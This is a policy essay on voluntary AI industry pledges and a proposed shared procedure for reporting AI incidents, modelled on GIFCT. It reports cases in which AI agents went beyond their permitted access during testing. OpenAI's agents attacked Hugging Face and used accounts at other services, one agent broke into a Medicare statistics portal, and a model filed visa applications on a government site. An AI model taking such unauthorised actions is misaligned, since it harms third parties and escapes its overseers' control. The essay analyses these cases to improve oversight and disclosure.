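Removing attack videos costs companies little, but an AI developer that delays a model by three months may lose customers and investors to a rival. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. The best parallel is the Christchurch Call's promise to review recommendation algorithms. That promise also affected the companies' main business, and it led to no publicly known change.

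Other AI promises, such as reporting an incident, require less sacrifice. Companies may sometimes accept larger sacrifices too. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity", but it did so alone and under intense scrutiny.

Developers could remove the competitive disadvantage by slowing down together, but competition law may forbid it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that companies would need a narrow waiver from the American government to discuss such an agreement.

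#### The number of participants

An attack video can spread from any site that hosts files, as one did from Streamable after the Buffalo attack, but few companies can train a frontier model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A pledge that covered the main developers in those two countries would therefore cover most of the frontier.

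That advantage may not last, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help end the July attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A pledge by a few American companies would not bind that model's maker or the people who download it.

#### What governments want

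Almost every government wanted the Christchurch video removed, whereas cyber norms ask governments to restrain themselves. AI is closer to the cyber case because governments want to use the technology. Lensen and colleagues describe how the US Department of War pressed developers to allow broad military use of their systems. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.

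A government can want control over AI without wanting developers to slow down. On 12 June the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, citing security concerns, and the company disabled both worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Other countries have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, leaders of about twenty countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that the leaders of the United States and China did not sign. Their absence matters more than the number of signatures, because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

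### A shared incident procedure

Developers are most likely to succeed in borrowing from GIFCT when they respond to an incident, because they mostly share an interest in containing the damage and the first steps take little effort. Two incidents in 2026 show what a common procedure could have changed.

#### What happened, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July, during an internal test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk OpenAI gave to reconstruct what happened next. On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again for help cancelling login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

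The Australian case took much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the rest of the account, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, which had not discovered the breach itself. Ministers described the impact as minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

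| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim knew of the intrusion | Before 16 July | After OpenAI's email of 10 September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim heard from OpenAI | 20–21 July | 10 September |
| Days from first access to OpenAI's notice | 9–10 | 84 |

#### What GIFCT's procedure would supply

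GIFCT's procedure is for violence by people, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, after which GIFCT issued an advisory to its members. If developers applied the procedure to AI agents, it would provide about half of what they need.

| Step | What GIFCT's procedure supplies | What developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A channel for early warnings among members | A way in for victims who are not members |
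| Activation | A decision by the operating board | A decision-maker independent of the companies under suspicion |
| Search | Shared hashes that members can look for | Shared traces of the intrusion, and a deadline for each developer to reply |
| Containment | Each company decides what to remove | A duty to stop the agents and preserve the records |
| Notice | Messages to members and the affected country's government | Direct notice to the victim, with a deadline |
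| Review | A short public summary and a debrief | An outside investigation with access to the developer's records |

The biggest difference is that a member's own software may cause an AI incident, whereas the attacker in GIFCT's incidents is an outsider. If companies on the operating board decided whether to activate the procedure, one of them could be voting on an investigation of itself.

If Hugging Face had sent every large developer a description of the intrusion on 13 July, with 24 hours to search their records and reply, OpenAI might have recognised its agents on 14 July, six days earlier than it did. Hugging Face would have gained little, because the attack was already over. But the agents had also used accounts at four other services, whose owners could have been warned earlier. This assumes that OpenAI could have found the connection in a day, which is uncertain.

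The same alert would not have helped Medicare, because no victim was in a position to send it. OpenAI was also unaware of the breach for at least part of the 55 days between 18 June and 12 August. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. Another 29 days passed before it emailed the agency.

If a rule had required developers to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been sent around 15 August, 26 days sooner, cutting the delay by less than a third. OpenAI could have shortened the rest only by noticing what its agents were doing at the time, which no procedure for sharing alerts can achieve.

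Governments need to prepare too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips, and staff took almost 36 hours to start dealing with the message. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. A list of duty officers on both sides would take little effort to keep and would probably have saved several days.

The agency's security chief also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. A short silence can be sensible while a flaw is unfixed. But a procedure should limit how long the silence lasts, because publicity may embarrass both the company and the government.

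#### How much of this exists already?

The first alert could go out under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. When the Forum described the pilot in May 2026, the six participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face was not included. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* had already described a plan to extend the pilot, starting with other frontier developers.

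The Forum warns that if sharing a concern automatically triggers a formal report, companies will share less. It also objects to deadlines so short that companies have to explain an incident before they understand it. Both concerns are fair, and a two-stage report would largely address them. The developer would give the victim the facts it knew within 72 hours, and a full analysis could follow a month later.

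OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". This wording lets the company decide how soon that is. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' products, also rejects strict publication timelines.

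The White House has been blunter. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website during testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. As with the Christchurch Call's "immediate" removal, developers need to know which event "immediately" is measured from. In the Medicare case, if it were measured from when the agent got in, nearly two months would have passed before OpenAI could comply.

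These arrangements might all miss warnings that come before an attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. No outsider had yet been harmed, so a procedure triggered by such harm would have started too late. Near misses therefore need their own reporting channel.

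### Designing a better pledge

A fixed reporting format would be the easiest improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, but notes that the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Whoever sets the questions should also limit the form of the answers, because essays are hard to compare. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a G7 process on AI, OpenAI describes how more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, examined its GPT-4o model. This is informative, but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI tests more thoroughly than a competitor. An incident form should ask for the dates of access, discovery and notice, the kind of harm, and how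 many similar runs the company examined.

The number of runs checked matters because careful companies will find more incidents. If one developer reports 10 incidents after checking a million runs and another reports 2 after checking 10,000, the second has the higher rate (200 per million runs, against 10), but the first would look five times worse if the reports gave only the incident counts.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents on 28 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share. Wong also wanted to learn from failures and near misses that governments and businesses encounter when using AI, so the evidence would not come only from developers. Starting small makes sense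 if the participants include countries where the large developers are based.

Outside checks need more independence than they have had. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, whose findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This was much better than an internal review alone, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. A pledge could require members to accept an investigator chosen by someone else and to publish a summary that they can edit only to remove security details.

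*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) looks to aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies have helped to improve safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, so a bad rating costs an operator money even without a fine. AI developers have no close equivalent yet, but insurers or large customers could ask for audit results before signing a contract.

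Entry rules should require proof of a few simple things, as GIFCT's do. Developers could be required to name an emergency contact, publish their safety framework and show that they keep usable records of what their agents do. It is harder to decide what to do with a member that stops complying. Expulsion would cut off contact, as it would have with X in the Christchurch Call. It would be better to mark the company's membership as lapsed on the public list after it misses a report, so that it loses the credit for belonging, but keep the emergency channel open so that victims can still contact it.

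Funding is independent only if a company cannot use it to punish the organisation that checks it. Members could pay fees based on their size, several years in advance, into a fund they do not control. In another arrangement, the aviation regulator pays for a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. Pilots can therefore report a mistake without sending it straight to the agency that might penalise them.

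People outside the companies need a say before a text is final. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* cites criticism that the 2025 AI summit in Paris invited very few civil society and academic organisations to the official event. More invitations alone would not solve this. The Global Network Initiative also published the conclusions of a later meeting in Geneva, where participants thought international forums had failed to show how outsiders' contributions affected the outcome. Conveners could publish a draft, collect objections and answer the main ones in writing. Organisations that AI agents have broken into should also help design the incident procedure, since they know what information they lacked.

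### The G7 lunch of June 2026

On 17 June 2026, during the G7 summit in Évian, France, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with heads of state and government. They included the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mistral AI. According to Axios' *New global order*, the leading AI executives sat among the politicians, "treated as peers".

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a coalition led by the United States to shape international rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." But the lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's reporting process for AI developers, even though ministers had updated it in May.

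Companies at the Christchurch Call summit in 2019 made a written list of promises. The lunch in Évian gave executives similar access to leaders without asking them for written promises. A private conversation may have helped leaders understand the technology, and one lunch is too short to negotiate standards. But nobody outside the room can hold a company to what its chief executive said there. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal the next day, no government at the lunch had obtained a promise from OpenAI about how quickly it would report such a breach.

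### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

A pledge can let companies and governments test a rule before it becomes compulsory. They may discover that a 24-hour deadline leads to guesswork, or that a definition leaves out near misses, and legislators can then write a better law. The White House accord leaves open the possibility of such a law. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the day-by-day record of the Medicare breach will be more useful to its drafters than another general promise. Simpson and colleagues address recommendations to national regulators as well as industry bodies.

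The opposing argument is that a pledge makes a law look unnecessary. Ministers can announce that they have acted, and companies can ask for time to show that voluntary measures work. The American order of June 2026 on access to frontier models explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have been planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. If the body fails, legislators may have waited a year or two before learning that it doesn't work.

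The Christchurch Call did not prevent new laws in Europe, but European governments already wanted them. The risk that voluntary commitments delay legislation is greater where a government is reluctant to regulate, as the current American administration mostly is.

Existing laws have gaps that a pledge could fill. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The Next Web points out that those rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. Developers could agree now to report such incidents, without waiting for either law to change.

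Governments can limit the risk of delay by fixing a date for legislation when they announce a pledge. They might commit to publish each company's reporting times after a year, and to introduce a bill if any company has repeatedly missed the deadline. That gives voluntary incident reporting a fair trial. Governments have less reason to wait before legislating on promises to hold back a dangerous model, because a law can bind the rivals each developer says it fears.
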